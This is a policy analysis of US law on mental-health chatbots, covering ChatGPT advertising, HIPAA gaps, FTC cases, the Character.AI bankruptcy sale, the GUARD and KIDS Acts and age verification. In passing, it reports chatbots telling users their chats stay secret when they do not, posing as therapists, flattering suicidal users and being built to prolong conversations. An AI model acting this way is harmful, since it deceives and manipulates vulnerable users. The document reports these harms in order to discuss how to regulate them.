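A chatbot company could show a user an advertisement for a sleep supplement because of what she wrote. If the advertisement were labeled, she would know that someone had paid for it, but not that her own message had triggered it.

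A supplement maker could also pay for the chatbot to recommend its product in the reply itself. This is the most dangerous arrangement because a user could not tell the advice from the promotion. If she is depressed, taking the supplement might also delay her treatment.

### Which chatbots carry advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The programme was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August and had reached 89 countries by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

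OpenAI states on its help page that it does not allow advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that it believes belong to under-18s. OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them at any time. When the test began, it excluded health as a whole. By August it was accepting some health advertisers, though not beside sensitive conversations, and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024.

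OpenAI chooses advertisements separately from writing the reply. According to EconoTimes, one system searches for advertisements that match the conversation, and a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation they want to appear in, but they receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Even so, when someone clicks on an advertisement aimed at conversations about insomnia, the advertiser can reasonably infer that the visitor was probably discussing insomnia.

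Published accounts conflict on whether ChatGPT also uses earlier conversations to choose advertisements. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it does not. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it for personalised advertisements if the user consents. Settings probably explain the difference, since OpenAI tells advertisers that it uses signals from a person's wider activity when personalisation is switched on.

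An exclusion that only keeps advertisements from appearing in mental health conversations would not stop a conversation about depression from influencing an advertisement shown beside a recipe the next day. It also depends on software recognising which conversations concern mental health. The software may not recognise a conversation about trouble sleeping as one of them, and the user may not think of it that way either.

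Other developers have different advertising policies. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that the company had no plans for advertisements in Gemini. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but it says it excludes conversations about health.

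OpenAI says advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's answers, according to TechInformed. A regulator could check this by asking ChatGPT the same thousand questions about sleep and low mood from accounts with and without advertising, then comparing how often it recommends an advertiser's product. The test would miss a subtler influence that affects both groups. For example, a company might train its chatbot to prolong conversations for all users.

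### The same words under HIPAA

If someone tells a psychiatrist, "I've been depressed since my divorce and I can't face work," the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) normally protects the record, but the law normally does not apply when they type the same words into ChatGPT.

This is because HIPAA regulates particular organisations, not health information in general. It binds health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle records for them. The Congressional Research Service points out that a chatbot may come under HIPAA if one of these organisations uses it to process patients' information. HIPAA would therefore protect the teacher's sentence if his clinic had given him the chatbot, but usually not if he had downloaded the same one himself. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law to cover the second case.

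In his June column for the AMA, Whyte wrote that Congress should protect these conversations "as if it were clinical data—because it is". He is right about how sensitive they are, but the law treats them very differently:

| What happens to the teacher's words | Told to a psychiatrist | Typed into a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The company or clinic stores them | HIPAA sets security rules; state law often sets how long to keep records | Mostly the company's own policy, which the FTC can hold it to |
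| Staff read them | HIPAA limits access to people who need it | No specific federal limit |
| A developer trains a model on them | Usually requires permission or the removal of identifying details | The company's policy and some state privacy laws |
| An advertiser receives them | Requires written permission | FTC law against unfair or deceptive practices |
| They leak | The clinic must notify him and the government | State breach laws, and sometimes the FTC's health breach rule |
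| A court demands them | Privilege usually protects them | No equivalent privilege |
| The business is for sale | HIPAA still binds a new provider that takes over the records | The company's policy and, in a bankruptcy, the judge |

### Storage, review and training

Most chatbot companies store conversations so that users can return to them. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Companies largely decide for themselves how long to keep conversations. OpenAI generally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep conversations for up to five years, instead of 30 days, if users let it train on them.

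A company's employees may read some of the conversations it stores, as OpenAI's reviewers do when its software detects a possible crisis. The company may also use conversations to train its next model, and models sometimes memorise unusual passages and repeat them. If the teacher deleted his message after training, this would remove it from the company's archive but would not undo its effect on the model.

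No general federal law forbids a company to train on adults' conversations if it is honest about doing so. Kentucky's attorney general has accused Character.AI's maker of dishonesty under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that it retroactively used people's data to refine its model and concealed how it used children's data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In several settlements since 2021, the FTC has made companies delete models they had built from improperly obtained data. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America raised that remedy in a letter about Character.AI's bankruptcy. Deletion is drastic, but it may be the only reliable way to undo the training.

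### The FTC's cases against mental health companies

The FTC has already punished mental health companies for giving patients' information to advertisers. BetterHelp, which connects people with therapists online, promised to keep users' health information private. According to the FTC, it then shared their email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire, including whether they had been in therapy before, with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat. Under a 2023 settlement, BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. In 2024 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Cerebral, a telehealth company that had passed on data about nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools on its website and apps.

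A chatbot company that promised confidentiality and then sent conversations to advertisers would face much the same accusations, though neither case involved a chatbot. A company that openly reserved the right to share conversations would be harder to prosecute for deception. In BetterHelp's case, the FTC also argued that sharing health data without clear consent was unfair in itself. The company settled, so no court ruled on that argument.

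The FTC can also act under its Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires some companies outside HIPAA to notify users and the FTC when someone obtains identifiable health information without the user's authorisation. That includes an advertiser that received the information from the company itself. Unlike the general ban on deception, the rule lets the FTC seek fines for a first offence. GoodRx, which offers prescription drug discounts, paid $1.5 million in 2023 in the first case under the rule.

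The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule probably does not cover most chatbots. It applies to "personal health records", which must be able to draw information from more than one source and exist mainly for the individual's use. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers many health apps. A chatbot built for mental health that combines a user's messages with sleep data from a watch probably qualifies. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health feature, which lets people connect their medical records, may also qualify. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation about a divorce probably does not. Congress could settle the question by adding mental health conversations to the rule.

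### The Grok exposure and demands from courts

More than 300,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became public in 2025. Some revealed names and passwords, according to the Congressional Research Service. Forbes reported that when users pressed a button to share a conversation, Grok created a web page for it that search engines could find. Someone who meant to send a chat to one friend could therefore make it public.

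The AMA warned in its letters that "a single weakness in a data center" could expose chatbot data, Healthcare Dive reported. The Grok exposure came from an ordinary feature, so better-protected data centres would not have prevented it. The AMA's request for safeguards against unintended sharing is much more relevant to this case. A law could, at very little cost, require companies to hide shared conversations from search engines unless the user chooses otherwise.

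Existing law does not cover such an exposure well. State breach laws typically cover details such as account numbers and passwords. Some also cover medical information, but not all cover an admission of depression. Even if the FTC's health breach rule applied to Grok, xAI could argue that users had authorised the disclosure by pressing the button. The counterargument would presumably be that users had agreed to share a link, not to publish a page.

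Courts can also order the disclosure of conversations. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege that protects what patients tell licensed psychotherapists from disclosure in federal cases. Chatbot users have no such privilege. If the teacher and his former wife fought over custody of their children, her lawyer could ask for his chats as evidence of his state of mind.

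Users' conversations can also be preserved and disclosed in lawsuits that don't involve them. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased. The order overrode OpenAI's policy, so people who had deleted their chats could not rely on its usual deletion schedule. The obligation to preserve new chats ended that September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

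### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put the business up for sale. The company's archive included conversations with chatbots that posed as therapists. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that one of these chatbots had told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

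Character.AI's written policy permitted the transfer of personal information if the company was sold, but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous", according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. State attorneys general also pointed to its statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

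Bankruptcy does not automatically cancel such promises. If a sale would break a company's privacy policy, the judge generally has to appoint an independent ombudsman and consider whether the sale would violate other laws. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the court ordered an ombudsman for Character.AI at the states' urging, and that the data privacy specialist Lucy Thompson took the role. She can advise the judge but cannot veto the sale.

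On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms for auctioning Character.AI users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. The archive linked chats to IP addresses and to the risk scores Character.AI had given flagged users. Under the terms, a buyer could have ignored requests to delete data and resold the conversations.

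The contract with the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, required a court order letting Character.AI transfer the chats without further consent from users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy and age checks would lapse once the sale closed. In late November the judge accepted the bidder's $10 million offer as the opening bid in the auction, on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer. The backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

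Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. User information would transfer with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not be transferred. The judge has not yet approved the sale, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

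Excluding minors is a real concession, but it depends on knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old would presumably be included in the sale. A 19-year-old whose account still contains what she wrote at 15 would probably be included too.

The argument about keeping chat histories is fair for people who still use the app. But Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to the Justice Department's filing, so at least 9 million of the 21 million US accounts were probably idle in a typical month. Their owners gain little from the transfer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the company should, at the very least, have to ask customers to opt in. The buyer could ask people when they next logged in, and erase the chats of anyone who refused or never came back. That would make the archive less valuable,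 but even if the whole $32 million were for the conversations, that is only about $1.70 per adult US account.

### How well the AMA's remedies fit

A ban on sharing data with advertisers would have stopped BetterHelp from sharing its users' data with them. It would not stop the sale of Character.AI, whose buyer says it wants to run the app, or the advertising in ChatGPT, because OpenAI matches the advertisements itself. To cover those cases, Congress would have to ban companies from using mental health conversations for advertising and separately restrict the sale of those conversations, as Utah already does for chatbot users' health data.

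A law that limited nearly every secondary use of a conversation, as HIPAA does for medical records, might also be easier to defend in court than one aimed only at advertisers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept pharmacy records of doctors' prescribing habits from drug marketers while letting many others use them. Patients, however, have a stronger claim to privacy than doctors did in that case.

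Consent gives users only weak protection. Character.AI's users had accepted a policy that allowed a transfer of their data, yet its chatbots told them their conversations were secret. Consent would mean more if the company asked about each use separately, in plain words, and let people who refused keep using the chatbot. It matters most for chatbots that can act in other accounts, such as email and calendars, which the AMA also wants to restrict, according to Medical Economics. A chatbot with a record of the teacher's depression might mention it in a message it drafted to his head teacher, even with no hacker or advertiser involved.

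Limits on data collection can't keep a chatbot from receiving the messages it needs to answer, but they could stop a company from also gathering a user's location or contacts. Limits on how long the company keeps messages would do more to protect privacy. If someone uses a chatbot steadily, a leak of five years of messages exposes about 60 times as much as a leak of 30 days of messages.

Extending HIPAA to chatbots would not deliver everything the AMA wants. HIPAA lets patients see their records and ask for corrections, but gives them no general right to have records deleted. Doctors need old notes to treat patients safely, and state laws often require them to keep those notes for years. A company whose chatbot does not provide medical care has much less reason to keep users' conversations.

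### Deletion, safety and evidence

Deleting conversations can protect a company as well as its users. The parents of Adam Raine built their case against OpenAI largely on their son's chats. If he had deleted them and OpenAI had erased its copies 30 days later, the family might have had nothing to show a court. Deletion would also weaken the AMA's proposed duty to report serious incidents, since relatives may take months to discover that a chatbot was involved.

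In its summaries of its letters, the AMA does not explain which should prevail. Congress could set a short default retention period and require companies to keep a conversation longer if a reviewer confirmed a serious danger or somebody reported harm. A longer period of two years would match the usual time limit for filing a wrongful-death suit in California and Florida.

Keeping every flagged conversation would be excessive. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed only about 1,780 of 11,410 flags, so the company could erase the other conversations on its normal schedule.

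The confirmed cases would be among a company's most sensitive records. The attorneys general tried to keep Character.AI's risk scores, among other things, out of the auction. A law that required companies to keep safety records would therefore also have to forbid selling them, training on them or using them for advertising. It would also need to name someone to take charge of the records if the company failed.

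Routine monitoring needs only a small sample of conversations, with names removed, which the company can delete after the review. Months of detailed conversation can identify a person even without a name, as Saubestre warned, so reviewers should see only the shortest extract that lets them judge the reply. They would need longer histories to detect harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, and the company could ask volunteers for those.

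## Protections for minors and the bills in Congress

Most of the AMA's requests cover users of every age, but the chatbot bills that have advanced furthest in Congress are mainly about children. The AMA's request on minors is short. According to Henry's summary, the AMA wants "stronger scrutiny" of technologies that affect children and adolescents, including age-appropriate testing and validation. It also wants tighter limits on sharing minors' data with advertisers and trackers than on sharing adults' data.

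In his June column, Whyte gave three developmental reasons: children and adolescents are easier to influence than adults, more likely to form emotional attachments, and less able to tell a human from a machine. The column cites no research for them. The third is probably true of seven-year-olds but doubtful for 16-year-olds, who may understand chatbots better than their parents do. That understanding may not protect them, though, since adults also become attached to chatbots they know are software.

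Testing and validation for an age group would mean showing that a chatbot works for users of that age. A crisis detector trained on adults' messages may miss the way a 12-year-old describes wanting to die. Advice to tell a parent is usually good but dangerous for a child whose parent is violent. The Therabot trial enrolled only adults, so its results cannot show that a chatbot would help a depressed teenager. The AMA's summaries don't specify age bands or pass marks, so Congress or a regulator would have to set them.

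### Three ways to protect a 15-year-old

Congress has considered three ways to protect minors like the 15-year-old in Whyte's column, who turns to a chatbot at night because she doesn't want to wake her parents.

Congress could ban companion chatbots for minors. A ban is simple, and it would keep an upset teenager away from a character that declares its love or pleads with her not to leave. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, so a company can do this without a law. But the teenager would still be upset, and might turn to a general-purpose chatbot or an obscure site that ignored the ban. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Some of them probably meant chatbots like ChatGPT, which a ban on companions might not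 cover.

Congress could instead require parental controls, such as time limits and alerts. These work best for families who already talk to each other. The girl in the column is hiding her distress from her parents, and most young people who ask chatbots for this kind of help tell nobody. She could also open a second account that her parents don't know about.

The third approach is to require safer design for everyone. A chatbot that detects suicidal users and doesn't flatter them protects the girl even if the company doesn't know her age, and it protects a 19-year-old too. The AMA's crisis rule works this way. The approach is less suitable for romantic role-play, which many adults want but children should not have. A sensible law would probably apply crisis detection to every user and keep age limits for the few features acceptable only for adults.

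In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls. The paper comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Ambrose thinks many bills copy methods that failed for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. The AMA's summaries of its letters include no request for a ban on minors' use or for age verification.

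### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) takes the first approach. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with 19 colleagues from both parties on 28 October 2025. Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

The committee rewrote the bill first. The official text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) prints the old version alongside the new one:

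| | As introduced | As the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove that they are adults | Users of any chatbot, or lose access to companions | Users of companion chatbots |
| When a chatbot must state that it is an AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Whom the offence of promoting suicide protects | Users of any age | Minors |
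| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Most of these changes make the bill easier to defend. The third leaves a gap, because a company would no longer commit the new offence by recklessly releasing a chatbot that urges adults to kill themselves.

The bill's effect depends on what counts as a companion. The new definition covers chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or "emotional interaction" in one of two ways. One is playing a persistent character that presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The other is showing persistent affection for the user or engaging in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user".

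That last phrase could cover many chatbots. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT every evening that she hates herself, and it replies warmly, ChatGPT is arguably a companion. OpenAI would then have to check every user's age or train ChatGPT to respond coldly to distress, which would be terrible for a suicidal user. Purpose-built chatbots also invite emotional disclosures. The bill exempts chatbots that cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose, so a tool that offers only set exercises would probably be exempt, but one that converses freely might not be. The ban could therefore keep teenagers from some of the purpose-built tools that the AMA praised.

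Other parts of the GUARD Act protect users of all ages. No chatbot could claim to be human or a licensed professional. Each would also have to state, at the start of a conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals", that it does not provide medical or psychological services. The bill makes no exception for a chatbot that the FDA has authorised to treat depression, so it would have to give this disclaimer even though it provides treatment.

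The US Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 for each violation of the age and disclosure rules. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not seek fines under the bill, and families would get no new right to sue.

### How age verification works, and how it fails

The GUARD Act would require companies to freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, until users proved they were adults. A company could check a government identity document, or rely on a bank, app store or operating system that had already checked one. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable method" that establishes adulthood with reasonable certainty, but a date of birth typed in by the user would not be enough.

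One such method might be software that estimates age from a selfie. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so that about two thirds of its estimates are within three years of the truth. The company can admit anyone who looks at least 18, or set the pass mark at 21 to be safer:

| True age | Error | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Wrongly admitted | 16% | 2% |
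| 17 | Wrongly admitted | 37% | 9% |
| 19 | Wrongly refused | 37% | 75% |
| 25 | Wrongly refused | 1% | 9% |

The numbers are illustrative, but any method of estimating age involves the same trade-off. The higher pass mark keeps out most teenagers but also refuses three quarters of 19-year-olds, who would then need to show a document. Real results could be worse, because a teenager can try again with make-up or better lighting. The bill does not define "reasonable certainty" as an error rate, so companies could not tell in advance whether the results in either column would meet the standard.

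Document checks are more accurate about age but no better at identifying who is using the account. A boy can borrow his brother's licence or use a phone set up in his mother's name. Some adults have no suitable document and would lose access to a legal product.

Age checks also put privacy at risk. People often confide in a chatbot because nobody knows who they are, and a document check can attach a legal name to a conversation about suicide. The GUARD Act would limit the data companies collect for age checks, require them to encrypt it, and forbid them to sell or share it. But companies could keep the data as long as they reasonably needed it to "maintain compliance", and they would have to recheck ages periodically.

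*US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the bill's age verification as privacy-preserving. Whether it preserves privacy depends on how a company carries it out. The safest arrangement is for a separate firm to confirm only that a user is an adult, without telling the chatbot company the user's name or learning which chatbot the user wants. The bill would allow this but does not require it.

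Age checks also raise a First Amendment problem, because adults would have to identify themselves before having lawful conversations. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling supports the GUARD Act only partly, because the Texas law concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, while most conversations with a companion chatbot are lawful at any age. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, despite the state's argument that it was protecting children.

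Supporters can reply that the bill regulates a product that imitates a relationship, not the expression of an idea. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was also unwilling, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The bill's findings call protecting children from companions "a compelling governmental interest", which the strictest constitutional test requires. But a court would decide for itself whether the interest is compelling, and would also ask whether a narrower law, such as one requiring parental controls or safer design, could protect children equally well.

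### The KIDS Act

The House passed lighter rules on 29 June 2026, when it approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill received 11 more votes than it needed. The Energy and Commerce Committee had approved an earlier version on party lines in March. Its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then agreed on a compromise.

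The KIDS Act is mostly about social media and games. Its chatbot rules, called the SAFE BOTs Act, take up about a page of the full text (Congressional Record, 2026). The SAFE BOTs Act is also a separate bill (H.R. 6489). The rules protect users who a company knows, or should know, are under 17. A chatbot must tell these users that it is an AI at the first interaction and whenever they ask. It may not state that it is a licensed professional. If a user "prompts the chatbot about suicide", it must provide details of a crisis hotline. Companies must also have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and their chatbots must suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted use.

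These rules are easy to follow and better than nothing, but they don't address the difficult cases. They don't protect 17-year-olds, and a younger teenager who hints at suicide over 40 messages without naming it may never trigger the hotline rule. Hardly anyone will see the break reminder, which has the same three-hour interval as New York's.

Roll Call reported that the bill would require new parental controls for chatbots. The text the House passed includes parental controls in its titles on social media and games, but not in its chatbot title.

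The KIDS Act does not explicitly require chatbot companies to verify age, but the words "should have known" may lead them to do so. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that services would collect more information about users' ages to protect themselves, probably through identity documents, face scans or software that analyses users' activity. The bill's part on social media platforms includes a clause stating that it does not require age verification, but the chatbot title has no such clause.

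The bill's most useful provision for this subject may be a study in which the National Institutes of Health would follow minors for four years. It would assess the risks and benefits of chatbots for their mental health, including loneliness, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Nobody has done such research, and it could help distinguish short-term relief from long-term dependence. But the results would arrive four years after enactment, when most of the chatbots studied would be obsolete.

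### The dispute over a duty of care

The House and the Senate disagree mainly over whether platforms should owe children a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA (S. 1748), would impose this duty on social media platforms. The harms it covers include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

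The KIDS Act contains its own version of KOSA, which requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" and specifies that this requirement does not create a duty of care. That version's list of harms covers threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception, but not mental health conditions.

If a platform's own research showed that a nightly notification made anxious 14-year-olds more anxious, a regulator could ask under the Senate's duty of care whether a reasonable company would have kept it. The House bill would require the company to let minors limit features that encourage compulsive use, with the most protective setting as the default. If the company did that, knowing that the notification worsened anxiety would probably not oblige it to do more.

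Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who is the Senate bill's lead sponsor, argues that companies will keep putting profit before children's safety unless they have a duty of care. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House version could let social media companies get lawsuits against them thrown out. Pallone replied that the KIDS Act was "a floor, not the ceiling" and would let states impose their own duty of care.

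Critics fear that a duty to prevent depression would lead platforms to delete anything about depression, including advice from people who have recovered. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned in his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people. Limiting the duty to design features such as notifications and autoplay would reduce both risks, but the line between design and content is not always clear. Free-speech groups also objected to the House bill, which dropped the duty. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet".

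This dispute matters less for mental health chatbots than its prominence suggests. The House's version of KOSA covers services that exist mainly to share users' content and that let people find and follow one another. ChatGPT doesn't fit that description, though Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, might. If the Senate's duty of care also applies only to social media, the makers of most mental health chatbots would owe no such duty under either version.

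### The August votes and the smaller bills

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and three other child-safety bills by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Of those three, two concern chatbots and one concerns AI toys.

Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) comes closest to the AMA's requests on advertising and data. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that endorsed the bill, reports that it would ban advertising to minors through chatbots, limit manipulative design and protect minors' data from use in training models. The committee removed a provision that would have let individuals sue, so enforcement would depend on public officials.

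The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) is mainly about parental controls, though it shares its short name with H.R. 7985, the House bill against impersonating professionals. Its sponsors include the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz. They announced it on 28 April, six days after the AMA's letters, but the timing is not evidence that the AMA influenced the bill. The GUARD Act and the KIDS Act both predate the letters.

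Several other bills overlap with these:

- The CHAT Act (H.R. 7218 and S. 2714) combines parental controls with a notice to users of all ages that they are talking to an AI. It covers chatbots whose "primary purpose" is to simulate companionship or therapeutic communication, which would include many purpose-built chatbots but probably not ChatGPT.
- The SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), from John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California, would create a broad federal framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that it responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.
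- A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would stop companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The bills define chatbots and companions differently, and a company can gain more from a narrow definition than from a weak rule. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

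### What the two main bills would give the AMA

The GUARD Act and the KIDS Act have official texts detailed enough to compare with the AMA's requests:

| The AMA's request | GUARD Act | KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review of chatbots that diagnose or treat | Absent | Absent |
| Safety monitoring and incident reports | Absent | Absent for chatbots; social media platforms face audits |
| Tell users that they are talking to a machine | Fully met | Partly met: under-17s only |
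| Disclose any human oversight | Absent | Absent |
| No posing as a licensed clinician | Fully met | Partly met: under-17s only |
| Recognise suicidal users and refer them to help | Absent, though inducing a minor to suicide becomes a crime | Partly met: only when an under-17 raises the subject |
| No advertising to minors | Absent | Absent from the chatbot title |
| Limits on collecting and keeping sensitive data | Absent, except for age-check data | Partly met: separate privacy rules for children and teenagers |
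| Stricter standards for minors, with age-appropriate testing | Partly met: a ban on companions, no testing | Partly met: a few duties, no testing |

Neither bill requires the age-appropriate testing that the AMA asked for. The GUARD Act bars minors from companion chatbots, which makes testing those for minors unnecessary. But teenagers could still use general-purpose chatbots that fall outside the bill's definition of a companion, and the bill doesn't require companies to test how those chatbots respond to teenagers.

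Adults would gain little beyond disclosure. If an adult asked a chatbot to treat her depression, the GUARD Act would require it to tell her that it was an AI and not a therapist, but would not require it to recognise that she was suicidal. H.R. 7985 would also protect adults, but only from chatbots that imply that they are licensed or that a professional is involved.

Neither main bill gives the FDA a role in regulating chatbots, and the Congressional Research Service's comparison of chatbot bills mentions none that would. None of these bills therefore appears to address the AMA's most important legal request, a clear rule on when a chatbot becomes a medical device. One reason may be that the committees treated chatbots as an online danger to children, like social media, rather than as a form of health care. Child safety also attracts bipartisan support much more easily than a dispute over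 FDA jurisdiction.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission can gather evidence about children and chatbots without a new law. On 11 September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluate and limit the risks of companion-style chatbots. The Congressional Research Service reports that the commission asked what the companies do to reduce harm, restrict minors' use and comply with privacy rules.

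The FTC opened the inquiry under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer its questions, and the agency can publish what it learns or use it to open cases. The Congressional Research Service described the inquiry in August 2026, eleven months after it began, without reporting any findings. Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media and video streaming companies to supply similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

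The companies' answers could still be valuable, because they may include internal tests and figures on minors' use that outside researchers cannot get. Congress could ask the FTC for an interim report.

### From September to the end of the Congress

After the August votes, KOSA was ready for the full Senate, but lawmakers would still have to reconcile it with the House's bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The KIDS Act needed a Senate vote, and several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The GUARD Act had been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May.

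A much broader proposal drew attention in mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The duty could cover ChatGPT and Claude, which a duty on social media platforms probably would not. It might also protect adults, but whether it would help someone with depression would depend on which harms it covered. A law designed to prevent catastrophic misuse might not cover a chatbot's effect on one person's mental health.

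Any bill that both chambers have not passed in identical form by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce it, but it will need new committee votes. Even a bill with wide support can lapse. In 2024 the Senate passed a package containing KOSA, including its duty of care, by 91 votes to 3, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The House never voted on it, and it lapsed the following January.

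## State laws and the question of federal preemption

Some states have already enacted several of the AMA's requests, though seldom in the form the AMA proposed. Legislatures have taken three main approaches, each with an early example from 2025: banning AI therapy (Illinois), permitting mental health chatbots under certain conditions (Utah), and requiring companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users (California).

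### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, bars people and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. After a hearing, the state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based partly on the harm done.

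Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025) quotes the sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, on the "horror stories" of AI posing as a licensed therapist to people in crisis. A rule against impersonation would have dealt with those cases. The act is much broader, since it also covers a chatbot that tells every user it is software.

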